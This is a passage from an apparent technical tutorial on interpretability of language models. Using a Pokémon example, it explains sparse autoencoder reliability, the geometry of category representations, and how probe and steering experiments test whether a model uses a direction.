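The dominant direction also makes some latents unreliable. Many newer autoencoders use TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents and sets the rest to zero, with no penalty on their strengths. Suppose the dominant part of an activation is $(100, 0)$. One latent with the direction $(1, 0)$ and a strength of 100 rebuilds it exactly. Two latents with the directions $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$ and a strength of 62.5 each also rebuild it exactly, because their second coordinates cancel. If both solutions fit within the limit, TopK doesn't favour the single latent, so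 the result depends on the random starting point. Ablating the first latent of the pair leaves $(50, -37.5)$, and the error in the second coordinate can do a lot of damage, which makes the latent look very important even though it has no meaning by itself.

This happened in GPT-2, where Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much ablating them hurt the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in an autoencoder trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. An L1 penalty grows with the total strength of the latents, so it discourages such pairs, whose strengths add up to 125 instead of 100. Adding this penalty to a TopK autoencoder raised the share of top-50 latents with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%. Autoencoders with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, like Bloom's, didn't have this problem in any of the models tested.

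Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to subtract the dominant direction from the activations, train the autoencoder on what is left, and add the direction back afterwards. With this change, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 latents in the affected models had a match. Researchers who already have an autoencoder can get a similar benefit by leaving out latents that partly align with the dominant direction.

The large activations probably don't explain why autoencoders did badly as probes. The remedy changed the average accuracy of sparse probes by less than one percentage point in every model. Also, AxBench and Kantamneni and colleagues' main experiments both used Gemma 2, where most of the important latents already had a match.

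Even with the remedy, only 44% to 68% of all latents had a match in a second autoencoder. Two latents matched if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7, meaning they could be up to 46 degrees apart. Someone who finds a Pokémon latent should therefore train another autoencoder from a different random start and check whether a similar direction appears.

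## How are categories and their members arranged?

Pokémon come in types, such as Electric and Fire, and are a kind of fictional creature. If a model represents all these categories, their directions may be related in a regular way, which would help predict how a probe responds to a species missing from its training data.

Park and colleagues' theory of word pairs doesn't cover such categories, which have no natural opposites. In a follow-up presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, they replaced the pairs with sets. They define a category by the tokens that belong to it, and a subcategory by a subset of those tokens.

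### A category as a vector with a length

Suppose that adding a direction $u$ to the final activation makes the next word more likely to be an animal. As with word pairs, adding $u$ must not change independent concepts, such as the language of the text. Park et al. add that it must not change the odds of one animal against another, because if it favoured dogs over cats, $u$ would be partly a dog direction.

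This extra condition is a strong one. Pushing along $u$ changes the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" in proportion to

$$u\cdot\big(g(\text{dog})-g(\text{cat})\big)$$

where $g(y)$ is the unembedding vector of token $y$ after whitening. (Whitening subtracts the average vector and multiplies by $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}$, which makes the vocabulary spread equally in all directions and turns the causal inner product into an ordinary dot product.) The change has to be zero, so "dog" and "cat" must have the same score on $u$. The same goes for any two animals, and for any two words that aren't animals. With a suitable choice of origin,

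$$u\cdot g(y)=\begin{cases}b & \text{if } y \text{ is an animal}\\ 0 & \text{if it is not}\end{cases}$$

The gap $b$ gives the category a natural length. Its vector is $v=b\,u$, and each word has a membership score

$$\frac{v\cdot g(y)}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

which is 1 for members and 0 for everything else. If "is a Pokémon" had such a vector, Pikachu and the most obscure species would be Pokémon to exactly the same degree. Park et al. don't expect training to produce this exactly, only scores that scatter closely around the two values.

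### From fictional creature to Pikachu

Their main theorem concerns a category $w$ and a subcategory $z$:

$$v_w\cdot(v_z-v_w)=0$$

The difference $v_z-v_w$ changes the odds of $z$'s members against the rest of $w$. Pushing along $v_w$ must not change those odds, so the two vectors are perpendicular. In other words, a subcategory's vector is its parent's vector plus something perpendicular to it. With invented numbers, the chain down to Pikachu could look like this:

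| Category | Vector | Added to the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional creature | $(2,0,0,0)$ | |
| Pokémon | $(2,2,0,0)$ | $(0,2,0,0)$ |
| Electric-type Pokémon | $(2,2,1,0)$ | $(0,0,1,0)$ |
| Pikachu | $(2,2,1,1)$ | $(0,0,0,1)$ |

The additions are also perpendicular to each other, as another part of the theorem requires. The category vectors themselves are not perpendicular, since those for Pokémon and Electric-type Pokémon have a cosine of 0.94.

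If the token "Pikachu" lies at $(2,2,1,1)$, its membership score is 1 for all four categories. A word like "window", at the origin, scores 0 for all of them. The Digimon Agumon is a fictional creature but not a Pokémon, so it must score 1 on the first vector and 0 on the others, which puts it at $(2,-2,0,0)$. The second coordinate separates Pokémon from other fictional creatures, but it isn't a direction for Pokémon, because on that coordinate alone "window" would look more like a Pokémon than Agumon does.

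A set of sibling categories, such as Electric, Fire and Water types, forms a polytope, a shape whose corners are the categories' vectors. Three categories form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron. All the corners contain the Pokémon vector, so the triangle is perpendicular to it, and moving from one corner to another changes the type without making the next word less likely to be a Pokémon. A union of neurons for the separate types would have no such shared part. Park et al. prove that if $k$ categories are mutually exclusive and the model can give them any probabilities, they have $k$ distinct corners, which span $k-1$ dimensions. Pokémon types aren't mutually exclusive, because many species have two types.

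### The WordNet test

WordNet is a database that sorts English words into a hierarchy, in which a dog is a mammal and a mammal is an animal. Park et al. used the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories that had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma 2B, a small Google model. (Pokémon would probably not qualify, since tokenizers split most species names.) They estimated each direction as

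$$u\propto\mathrm{Cov}(g_w)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[g_w]$$

where $g_w$ is the vector of a random member of category $w$. This is close to the Fisher discriminant, except that it uses only the members. Whitening has already put the average word at zero, so the members' mean serves as the difference of means.

The researchers fitted each vector on 70% of a category's words. The held-out words had membership scores close to 1 on average, and random words had scores close to 0. The held-out words also scored near 0 when the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, which turned each category into a random set of vectors. Random words are easy negatives, though, and this comparison didn't test whether mammals score 0 on the bird vector, as they should.

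The researchers then calculated how adding the animal vector minus the plant vector would change the model's prediction of the next word. On average, the log-odds of an animal word against a plant word rose by 5.1, while those of a reptile against a mammal fell by only 0.06. Individual reptile-mammal pairs still moved by about 1.2 in one direction or the other, which changes the odds by a factor of about three.

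For the noun categories, the child's addition was also nearly perpendicular to the parent's vector. The cosine between them was close to zero in both Gemma and Llama 3 8B, but not when the whitening step was left out.

### Would nonsense categories do the same?

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that these results are trivial, because almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

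The arithmetic is short. Take two random vectors of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions, and rotate the space so that the first becomes $(1,0,0,\dots)$. Their cosine is now the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages $1/4096$. The cosine therefore has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{4096}}=\frac{1}{64}\approx 0.016$$

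About 95% of random pairs of directions have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03, which means an angle between 88 and 92 degrees. Among 1,000 random directions, which form almost 500,000 pairs, the largest cosine would be about 0.08. So if the directions for "is a Pokémon" and "is a city" have a cosine of 0.02, we learn nothing about how the model relates the two.

Whitening adds to the effect. In a model with no more tokens than dimensions, it would make all the token vectors perpendicular, or very nearly so, whatever the tokens meant. Gemma 2B has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make them all perpendicular, but it still tends to bring them closer to it.

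Once the words are perpendicular, any nested categories have perpendicular additions. Let "Pikachu", "window" and "Tuesday" lie at $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and call all three of them glorps. If a category's vector is the average of its members, the glorp vector is $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$. What Pikachu adds to it is $(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13)$, and the dot product of the two is zero. (The critics' own example adds the members up instead of averaging them, and then this relation fails.)

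The critics also ran the original code on five categories of roughly 100 unrelated things each. The plots showed the same right angles and polytopes as the plots for animals, and so did plots made from random, untrained unembedding vectors. The polytopes are hardly surprising, since any three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line.

A member of the original team replied in the comments on an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, pointing to new controls in the revised paper. The first control replaced each parent with a random category, and the cosines were then far from zero. This is expected, because if $v_z$ and $v_w$ are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between $v_z-v_w$ and $v_w$ is −0.71. So perpendicular category vectors alone can't explain the original result.

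The perpendicularity could still come from nesting, as with the glorps, and the second control showed that nesting does produce it. With shuffled vectors, the additions remained perpendicular as long as the parent's words included all of the child's. Park et al. then estimated every category from its own random 70% of words, which breaks the nesting. The cosine between additions moved to around −0.2 for the shuffled categories but stayed near zero for the real ones. A calculation with perpendicular words gives similar figures for the shuffled case, about −0.24 if the child has half of the parent's words and −0.16 if it has a quarter. The real categories stay near zero because their members resemble each other, so different samples of a category's words have nearly the same average.

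The critics also objected that words for joy scored around zero on the sadness vector, where they had expected negative scores. According to the reply, their plot did not include a joy vector, and one computed from their word lists had a cosine of 0.22 with the sadness vector. A positive value fits the theory, because both vectors should contain the vector for emotions in general. The critics still worried about steering, but the reply's figures imply that joy minus sadness has a cosine of −0.68 with sadness, so adding this difference would steer the model away from sadness.

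The controls are a good answer to the objection about perpendicular additions, at least for real categories with many single-token members, but they don't answer the objection to using the polytopes as evidence. The reply says the theory actually predicts that words cluster at the corners, and concedes that they are somewhat dispersed in practice.

### Words that keep the same company

Even if the pattern depends on real categories, the model may not have learned anything specific to hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the observation that words close together in WordNet appear near each other in text more often than they would by chance. In the curve they fitted for a small hierarchy of organisms, this excess falls by about 70% with each additional step between two words in the hierarchy.

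They built artificial word vectors from such a curve alone. The additions in these vectors were nearly perpendicular to the parents, and random parents again gave cosines far from zero. Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors behaved the same way. The theory also predicts that broad differences, such as plants against animals, should account for the most variation, followed by finer ones, such as birds against fish. Gemma matched this pattern much better than shuffled labels did. The proofs cover simple word vectors, not transformers, and the tests left out words with several meanings among the candidates.

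Under this explanation, the category "is a Pokémon" would be hard to separate from the topic of Pokémon. "Pikachu" appears near "Charmander", but also near "Ash" and "Poké Ball". Vectors that reflected only these co-occurrences would put all four close together and produce a direction for the topic, much like the latents found in GPT-2 small.

### Hierarchies in the middle layers

These results all concern single tokens at the end of the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) examines the middle layers and names of any length, such as Babe Ruth, who was a baseball player and therefore an athlete. The researchers studied Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B, using hierarchies of locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. They kept only relations that the model got right in a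 multiple-choice test.

To complete "Osaka is part of", a model has to get from its activation at "Osaka" to "Japan". The researchers approximated this computation by a linear map,

$$R(s)=Ws+b$$

where $s$ is the activation at the last token of the child's name. $W$ records how much each coordinate of a later activation changes when a coordinate of $s$ changes, averaged over examples. They then ran the map backwards from the parent's activation $o$ to get a vector for "is part of Japan":

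$$v\propto W^{\dagger}(o-b)$$

Here $W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse that keeps only a limited number of dimensions. They fitted a separate map for each level of each hierarchy and assigned every child to the parent whose vector gave the highest dot product.

The test used whole branches that were missing from training. For locations, the researchers trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. This is possible because the vector for Egypt comes from activations at the word "Egypt", so the map needs no Egyptian cities in its training data. To check whether the vectors affect the model's answers, the researchers subtracted the vector of the correct parent, added another parent's, and counted a success if the model then found the new parent likelier. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over levels:

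| Domain | Correct parent | Successful interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | 68% | 67% |
| Research topics | 52% | 35% |
| People | 89% | 65% |
| Organisations | 93% | 57% |
| Organisms | 72% | 57% |

Averaging the children's activations found the correct parent only 29% to 47% of the time. A linear classifier did better than averaging but worse than the maps in every domain, even though its training data included some test examples.

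The levels aren't always consistent. Llama's vectors placed the dolphin correctly among the cetaceans but then classed it as a fish. In a strict hierarchy, every cetacean must also be a mammal. By analogy, a model's vectors might class Pikachu as both an Electric type and a Digimon.

Accuracy was highest and interventions worked best when $W^{\dagger}$ kept about 150 to 250 dimensions, out of the roughly 3,000 to 5,000 in the models' activations. These dimensions were largely specific to a domain. A map trained on one domain often found the right parents in another, but interventions worked much less often, and almost never for some pairs of domains.

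Sakata and colleagues nevertheless found that hierarchies in different domains have similar shapes. The vectors cluster by branch, and within a branch they often spread out by level. To compare shapes without matching individual points, the researchers used a method from topology that tracks how the points in a cloud connect as the maximum distance for linking them increases. By this measure, two domains were typically 0.3 to 2.5 apart, while a domain and nouns from ordinary text were around 4.3 apart. This comparison is less convincing than the accuracy results because the vectors for the hierarchies had passed through the maps, while the activations for the ordinary nouns came straight from the model. That difference alone could change the shape of a cloud.

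### Categories as lists of requirements

In a tree, each category has one parent. The Pokémon Magnemite is both an Electric and a Steel type, so it belongs on two branches. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, proposes a structure that allows this. It comes from formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that starts from a table of objects and attributes:

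| | Fictional | Creature | From the Pokémon franchise | Electric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pikachu | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Charmander | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Agumon | yes | yes | no | no |
| Ash | yes | no | yes | no |
| Electric eel | no | yes | no | yes |

A concept is a set of objects paired with a set of attributes, where each set determines the other. Pikachu and Charmander share exactly the first three attributes, and they are the only objects in the table with all three, so these two objects and three attributes form the concept "Pokémon". Adding "electric" narrows the concept to Pikachu, while dropping "from the Pokémon franchise" widens it to fictional creatures, including Agumon. The concepts form a lattice, in which any two have a broadest concept contained in both and a narrowest concept containing both.

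In a model, each attribute $m$ would have a direction $d_m$ and a threshold $\tau_m$, and an object with activation $h$ would have the attribute if

$$h\cdot d_m\ge\tau_m$$

Each attribute then cuts the space in two, and a category is the region on the correct side of every cut. This region may not have a single direction of its own. Suppose the thresholds for "creature" and "from the Pokémon franchise" are both 1, and Pikachu scores 1.2 on each. Ash scores 0 and 3, Agumon scores 3 and 0, and "window" scores 0 on both. Only Pikachu passes both thresholds, but no linear probe on these two scores can separate it from the other three, because it lies inside the triangle they form.

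Xiong also defines a graded version of "every A is a B". Let $\pi_A(m)$ be concept A's average score on attribute $m$, with each concept's list of scores rescaled to length 1. Then

$$\text{inclusion}(A\text{ in }B)=\frac{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))\,\sigma(\pi_A(m))}{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))}$$

where $\phi(x)=\log(1+e^x)$ gives more weight to attributes that are strong in B, and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is high when A has them. For example, let Pokémon have the scores $(1,0)$ on "from the franchise" and "electric", and let Electric-type Pokémon have $(0.71,0.71)$. The inclusion of Electric types in Pokémon is 0.67, and the reverse is 0.62. The order is right but the gap is small. The rescaling keeps every $\pi$ between −1 and 1, so inclusion always lies between 0.27 and 0.73, and only comparisons between such values mean much.

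Xiong tested the models on WordNet words for animals, plants, food, events and cognition, and reports that their embeddings encode lattices of this kind. GPT-4o proposed the attributes and decided which words had them, so the tests measure the models' agreement with GPT-4o as well as with the world.

### What happens to a Pokémon that the probe never saw?

Suppose the language model knows Magnemite, but the researcher left Magnemite out when fitting the Pokémon direction. On Park et al.'s account, Magnemite's membership score should be about 1, the same as Pikachu's. Its Electric and Steel types should not affect this score. Agumon should score about 0.

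If the category were as meaningless as the glorps, Magnemite would score about 0, but the training examples would still score perfectly. The average of 100 perpendicular words of length 1 has a squared length of $1/100$. Its dot product with each training word is also $1/100$, so each of them scores 1, while its dot product with an unseen word is 0. A high score for Magnemite would therefore rule out the possibility that the category is as meaningless as the glorps, which a high score for a species in the training data can't do.

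If co-occurrence is all that matters, Magnemite should score high as long as people write about it alongside other Pokémon. But Ash and "Poké Ball" should score high too, and a rarely mentioned species should score lower.

Sakata and colleagues' results suggest that a vector computed from the word "Pokémon" would usually match Magnemite better than the vectors for rival categories would, even if the map's training data included no Pokémon. Their error rates of 7% to 48% for Llama 3.1 8B suggest that some species would be misclassified. A map trained on organisms or people might still classify Magnemite correctly, but would probably be of little use for steering.

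On the lattice account, Magnemite counts as a Pokémon only if it meets the threshold for every attribute. It looks like a steel ball with magnets attached, so it may score too low on "creature" however strongly the model associates it with the franchise. An ordinary linear probe could still accept it, because a high score on one attribute can make up for a low score on another. For the same reason, the probe might accept Ash, who is a human character in the franchise.

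Magnemite's score alone isn't enough to distinguish these accounts, since it could be high under most of them. Scoring Ash and Agumon with the same probe would help. A high score for Ash would suggest that the direction reflects co-occurrence or doesn't require something to be a creature, and a high score for Agumon would suggest that it represents fictional creatures in general.

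## Does the model use the direction?

The model might not use the direction even if the direction passes every test so far, giving high scores to Magnemite and low ones to Ash, Agumon and "window".

Leaving out the normalisation step, a neuron in a later layer receives the input $r\cdot h$, where $r$ is its list of weights. Moving the activation by $\alpha d$ changes this input by $\alpha\,(r\cdot d)$. The Pokémon direction in the first example was $d=(0.6, 0, 0.8)$. Moving Pikachu's activation along $d$ doesn't change the input to a neuron with the weights $(0.8, 0, -0.6)$, because $r\cdot d = 0.48-0.48=0$. If all later weights were like this, the rest of the model couldn't use the direction, even if a probe could read the concept from it perfectly. In a real model, moving the activation along almost any direction will change the inputs to some later neurons a little, so the practical question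 is how much the output changes.

A model may not use a concept that a probe can read from its activations. The concept may be a by-product. For example, if a model represents Japanese names and cartoon creatures for other purposes, a probe can combine the two into a rough Pokémon detector. The task may also not require the concept, as when the model continues "The number of letters in Pikachu is". Sometimes the model has the relevant information but doesn't use it in its answer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes models whose activations encoded which of two things causes the other, but whose yes-or-no answers failed to express it.

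To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers change the activations along it and watch the output.

### Adding, removing and swapping

As a formula, steering is

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

The strength $\alpha$ needs a suitable unit, because a push of length 5 is large if activations have a length of 10 but negligible if they have a length of 500. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, multiply $\alpha$ by the average length of an activation at that layer. *Steering the Language Axis* instead multiplies it by the gap between the average scores of texts in two languages. With the second unit, $\alpha=1$ would move a name along the direction by the gap between the average scores of Pokémon and other names.

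The formula for removing the direction (ablation) is

$$h' = h - (h\cdot d)\,d$$

This leaves a score of zero, which isn't always a neutral value. If the names in a dataset score 1.2 on average, zero may be lower than any ordinary name scores. *Steering the Language Axis* therefore removes only the deviation from the average activation $\mu$:

$$h' = h - \big((h-\mu)\cdot d\big)\,d$$

Pikachu's activation, $(2, 1, 3)$, then becomes $(0.56, 1, 1.08)$, which has the average score of 1.2.

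The third method, swapping (or activation patching), takes two prompts and copies an activation from one run of the model into the other. Copying Pikachu's whole activation into a sentence about a dog called Rex shows whether anything at that token and layer affects the output, but it also brings along everything else about Pikachu, such as being yellow. A more precise test swaps only the score:

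$$h'_{\text{Rex}} = h_{\text{Rex}} + \big((h_{\text{Pikachu}}-h_{\text{Rex}})\cdot d\big)\,d$$

If Rex's activation is $(1, 2, 0.5)$, its score is 1. Giving it Pikachu's score of 3.6 changes the activation to $(2.56, 2, 2.58)$ and leaves the part perpendicular to $d$ unchanged.

### Turning Rex into a Pokémon

A model will probably continue "Rex is a kind of" with "dog" or "dinosaur". To test the Pokémon direction, a researcher can raise Rex's score to the Pokémon average and see what happens to

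$$m = \log P(\text{Pokémon}) - \log P(\text{dog})$$

The push should be added at "Rex" rather than at "of". Late in the model, the activation at "of" is mostly a prediction of the next word, so a direction that merely promotes the word "Pokémon" would raise $m$ if added there. A push at "Rex" raises $m$ only if later layers move information from that token to "of". A second prompt whose answer isn't the word "Pokémon" also helps, such as "To catch Rex, you need a", where the push should make "Poké Ball" more likely relative to "leash".

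The same prompt with Pikachu's name provides a scale for the result:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{Rex, shifted}} - m_{\text{Rex}}}{m_{\text{Pikachu}} - m_{\text{Rex}}}$$

Suppose $m$ is −5 for Rex and 7 for Pikachu, and the push raises Rex's value to 1. The effect is then $6/12$, or half of what replacing the name achieves. With comparisons added, the results might look like this (all numbers invented):

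| Vector added at "Rex", all of equal length | "Pokémon" against "dog" | "Digimon" against "dog" | Change on neutral text (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon direction | +6.0 | +1.0 | 0.02 |
| Digimon direction | +1.5 | +5.5 | 0.02 |
| Largest effect among 100 random directions | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0.01 |

The random directions show how much adding any vector of that length disturbs the model. If the Pokémon direction were no better than a random one, it would have a 1 in 101 chance of having a larger effect than all 100 of them. If the Digimon direction also raised "Pokémon" by 6, both directions would probably represent monsters in general. The last column shows the side effect on unrelated sentences, measured as in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. If a direction makes the model treat Rex as a Pokémon but also disrupts its output on sentences about tax law, the direction isn't specific to Pokémon.

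Random directions are a weak baseline, especially for removal. In 4,096 dimensions, removing a random direction takes away only $1/4096$ of an activation's squared length on average, whereas activations often vary a lot along a probe's direction. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) therefore also removes random directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the probe's direction. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) includes another useful control, refitting the classifier on shuffled labels.

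*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) includes a comparison with related concepts but not one with random directions. Removing the direction for one moral category from OLMo-2 7B hurt the model more on text about that category than on text about five others. The researchers call the result preliminary because, without testing random directions, they can't rule out that removing any stable direction would have a similar effect.

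### Early evidence from truth in LLaMA-2

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark used both swapping and steering to study whether LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters represent the truth of simple statements. These models are far weaker than current ones.

Marks and Tegmark first swapped activations to find which tokens and layers to look at. Their prompt gave two statements, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, and then "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". Replacing Chicago with Toronto makes the last statement true. They saved the activations from the Toronto version and copied them into the Chicago version, one token and layer at a time. Each time, they measured how much more likely "TRUE" became relative to "FALSE".

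Activations in three places mattered in the 13B model. Those at the city's name probably represented the city. Those at the end of the prompt already contained the answer, since the unembedding turned them into words such as "true". The third place was in between, at the statement's last word and full stop, where Marks and Tegmark guessed that the model stored whether the whole statement was true. The 7B model showed the same pattern. The 70B model showed it for statements about cities but not for translations of Spanish words.

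This suggests running the same search for a Pokémon before choosing a token. "Is a Pokémon" may be easiest to change at "achu", but a property of a whole sentence, such as being about a Pokémon battle, may be at the full stop.

### A truth direction that changes with the layer

In the activations at the full stop, true and false statements formed two clearly separate groups in the 13B and 70B models. The direction from one group to the other sometimes differed between kinds of statement. In the early layers of the 13B model, the direction for statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations ("The city of Paris is not in France"). The two directions were at right angles at layer 12 and lined up in later layers. Model size also made a difference, as the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite in the 13B model but the same in the 70B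 model.

Marks and Tegmark suspect that this is due to the association between Paris and France, which goes with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Let $t$ be what truth adds to an activation and $a$ what association adds, and suppose they are perpendicular. The difference between true and false is then $t+a$ for plain statements and $t-a$ for negated ones, and the cosine between these is

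$$\frac{\lVert t\rVert^2-\lVert a\rVert^2}{\lVert t\rVert^2+\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

The cosine is −0.8 when association is three times as strong as truth, 0 when they are equally strong, and 0.8 when truth is three times as strong. In a model that already has the association and then computes truth gradually, the cosine would pass through all these values over successive layers.

Marks and Tegmark checked how much their probes depended on such features by training them on one kind of statement and testing them on others, including negations, translations, number comparisons and claims about companies. The probes generally transferred well in the 13B and 70B models. Those trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. Adding opposite statements to the training data improved transfer, partly because probes that had seen the word "not" did better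 on other negated statements.

Another check used probes trained to separate likely from unlikely endings in text unrelated to facts. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tended to be unlikely, so the truth probes must have detected something other than how likely the text was.

### Making false statements count as true

Marks and Tegmark then tried to change the models' answers by shifting the activations they had located at the end of the statement. They took directions from one kind of statement and tested them on another, the Spanish translations. They measured success on the same scale as in the Rex test, but with $P(\text{TRUE})-P(\text{FALSE})$ in place of $m$. An effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements as true as confidently as it labelled true ones, or the reverse.

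They compared logistic regression, the difference of means and contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction that separates pairs of opposite statements without knowing which is true:

| Training statements | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
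| | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
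| | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The three methods classified the translations about equally accurately, but the difference of means usually changed the answers more than the other two did. This is consistent with the later finding that the best probe and the best steering vector differ.

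The vectors in this comparison differed in length, however. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement raised its score on the corresponding probe to that of the average true statement. For a probe with the unit direction $w$, this gives the vector $(w\cdot\Delta)\,w$, where $\Delta$ is the difference of means. This vector is shorter than $\Delta$ unless the two directions coincide, and at an angle of 60 degrees it is half as long. Some of logistic regression's poor results in the 13B model may therefore come from its shorter vector.

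The last two rows are a reason for caution, because directions for likely text changed many answers even though they were poor truth probes. Marks and Tegmark point out that true translations were nearly always likely ones, with a correlation of 0.95, so on this test a push towards "likely" could work much like a push towards "true". They couldn't explain why adding "smaller than" statements made the probes more accurate on the translations but the vectors less effective in the 13B model. None of their experiments could separate "true" from "commonly believed".

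### Hundreds of concepts

Later studies have steered far more concepts. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), by Daniel Beaglehole and others, was published in *Science* in February 2026. According to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, it covered 512 concepts of five kinds: fears (such as of marriage or buttons), experts, moods, favourite places and personas such as Ada Lovelace.

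To get a vector for the fear of marriage, the researchers gave a model many prompts asking for its thoughts on a general statement. Half of the prompts began with an instruction to speak as someone afraid of marriage. They then trained a recursive feature machine, a nonlinear classifier $f$, to tell the two halves apart by their activations. At each activation $h_i$, the gradient $g_i$ gives the direction in which the classifier's output rises fastest. The concept vector is the main direction (the top eigenvector) of

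$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,g_i^\top$$

which is the direction that $f$ responds to most on average. For a linear probe, every gradient equals the weight vector $w$, so the method would simply return $w$.

Beaglehole and colleagues found that newer and larger models were easier to steer. The vectors also transferred between human languages, and adding several together could steer a model towards more than one concept at once.

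How well a concept's vector works can depend heavily on which token the activations are read from. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) re-examined the same 512 concepts. Each prompt ended with a few formatting tokens that introduce the model's reply. In Llama 3.1 8B, vectors from activations at the first of these tokens worked for 75% of the fears. Vectors from two tokens later, where the *Science* study had read the activations, worked for only about 10%. Vectors for moods worked better at the later token, for 99% of moods compared with 73% at the first.

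The *Science* study's choice of token gave successful vectors for 49% of all the concepts in this model. Davarmanesh and colleagues raised this to 78% by picking, at each layer, the token with the most attention to the instruction. They then reached about 95% by also replacing the yes-or-no labels with the amount of attention and using a statistical test to choose which layers to steer. So if a Pokémon vector fails to change Rex, the researcher may have read the activations at the wrong token.

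Scherbakov and colleagues got good results steering with a plain difference of means for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception. For each pair, language models wrote 1,000 stories expressing each side, from shared set-ups, at a cost of about $0.48. Another language model scored the steered answers on how well they expressed the concept, how well they fitted the prompt and how fluent they were. On prompts related to the concept, the answers scored between 1.18 and 1.27 out of 2 in three models at the best layer and strength. The difference of means scored far lower in AxBench, but its prompts were unrelated to the concept, so the two results aren't directly comparable. "Is a Pokémon" has no opposite, so the Pokémon version would need pairs such as a story about a Pokémon and the same story about a Digimon.

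### When steering works for the wrong reason

If pushing the activations along a direction changes the output as expected, the model can respond to that direction, but it may not rely on it without the push. Jiang points to work by Makelov and others in which an intervention changed the output as if a feature had changed, but through a normally dormant pathway.

A probe and an intervention can both succeed with a direction that the model doesn't use on ordinary text. Suppose that being a Pokémon raises the first coordinate of an activation from 0 to 2, but no later layer reads that coordinate. Raising the second coordinate makes later layers write "Pokémon", but on ordinary text it is always 0, and the model recognises Pokémon by a third coordinate. In the first two coordinates, the direction $d=(0.71, 0.71)$ is a perfect probe, since Pikachu scores 1.41 and Rex scores 0. Giving Rex Pikachu's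 score moves its activation from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. The second coordinate is now 1, so the model writes "Pokémon".

Removing $d$ wouldn't expose the mistake, because it would turn Pikachu's activation from $(2, 0)$ into $(1, -1)$, which changes the second coordinate too. Adding the difference of means to Rex's activation would expose it. That difference is $(2, 0)$, so it changes only the coordinate that nothing reads, and the output stays the same. In general, adding the true difference between the groups changes an activation only in ways that Pokémon and other names really differ. An estimate from a small sample contains noise, which could still activate a dormant pathway, and a direction trained to change the output is especially likely to activate one.

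The size of the push matters for a similar reason. *Steering the Language Axis* tried strengths up to 30 times the normal gap between two languages. If the model treats Rex as a Pokémon only at 30 times the normal gap, the result is weak evidence of how it treats Pikachu, whose activation never lies that far along the direction.

### What removal can show

If the model relies on a direction, removing it should change the model's behaviour predictably. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a test of a direction linked to derailed answers. Removing the direction at a single layer might not be enough, because later layers can write it back, so the researchers removed it at all 80 layers. Derailed answers fell from 21 to 9 out of 50, and from 23 to 5 in a second run with a direction computed from the other half of the data. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23 derailed answers.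 The remaining failures suggest that the direction accounts for most of the behaviour, but not all of it.

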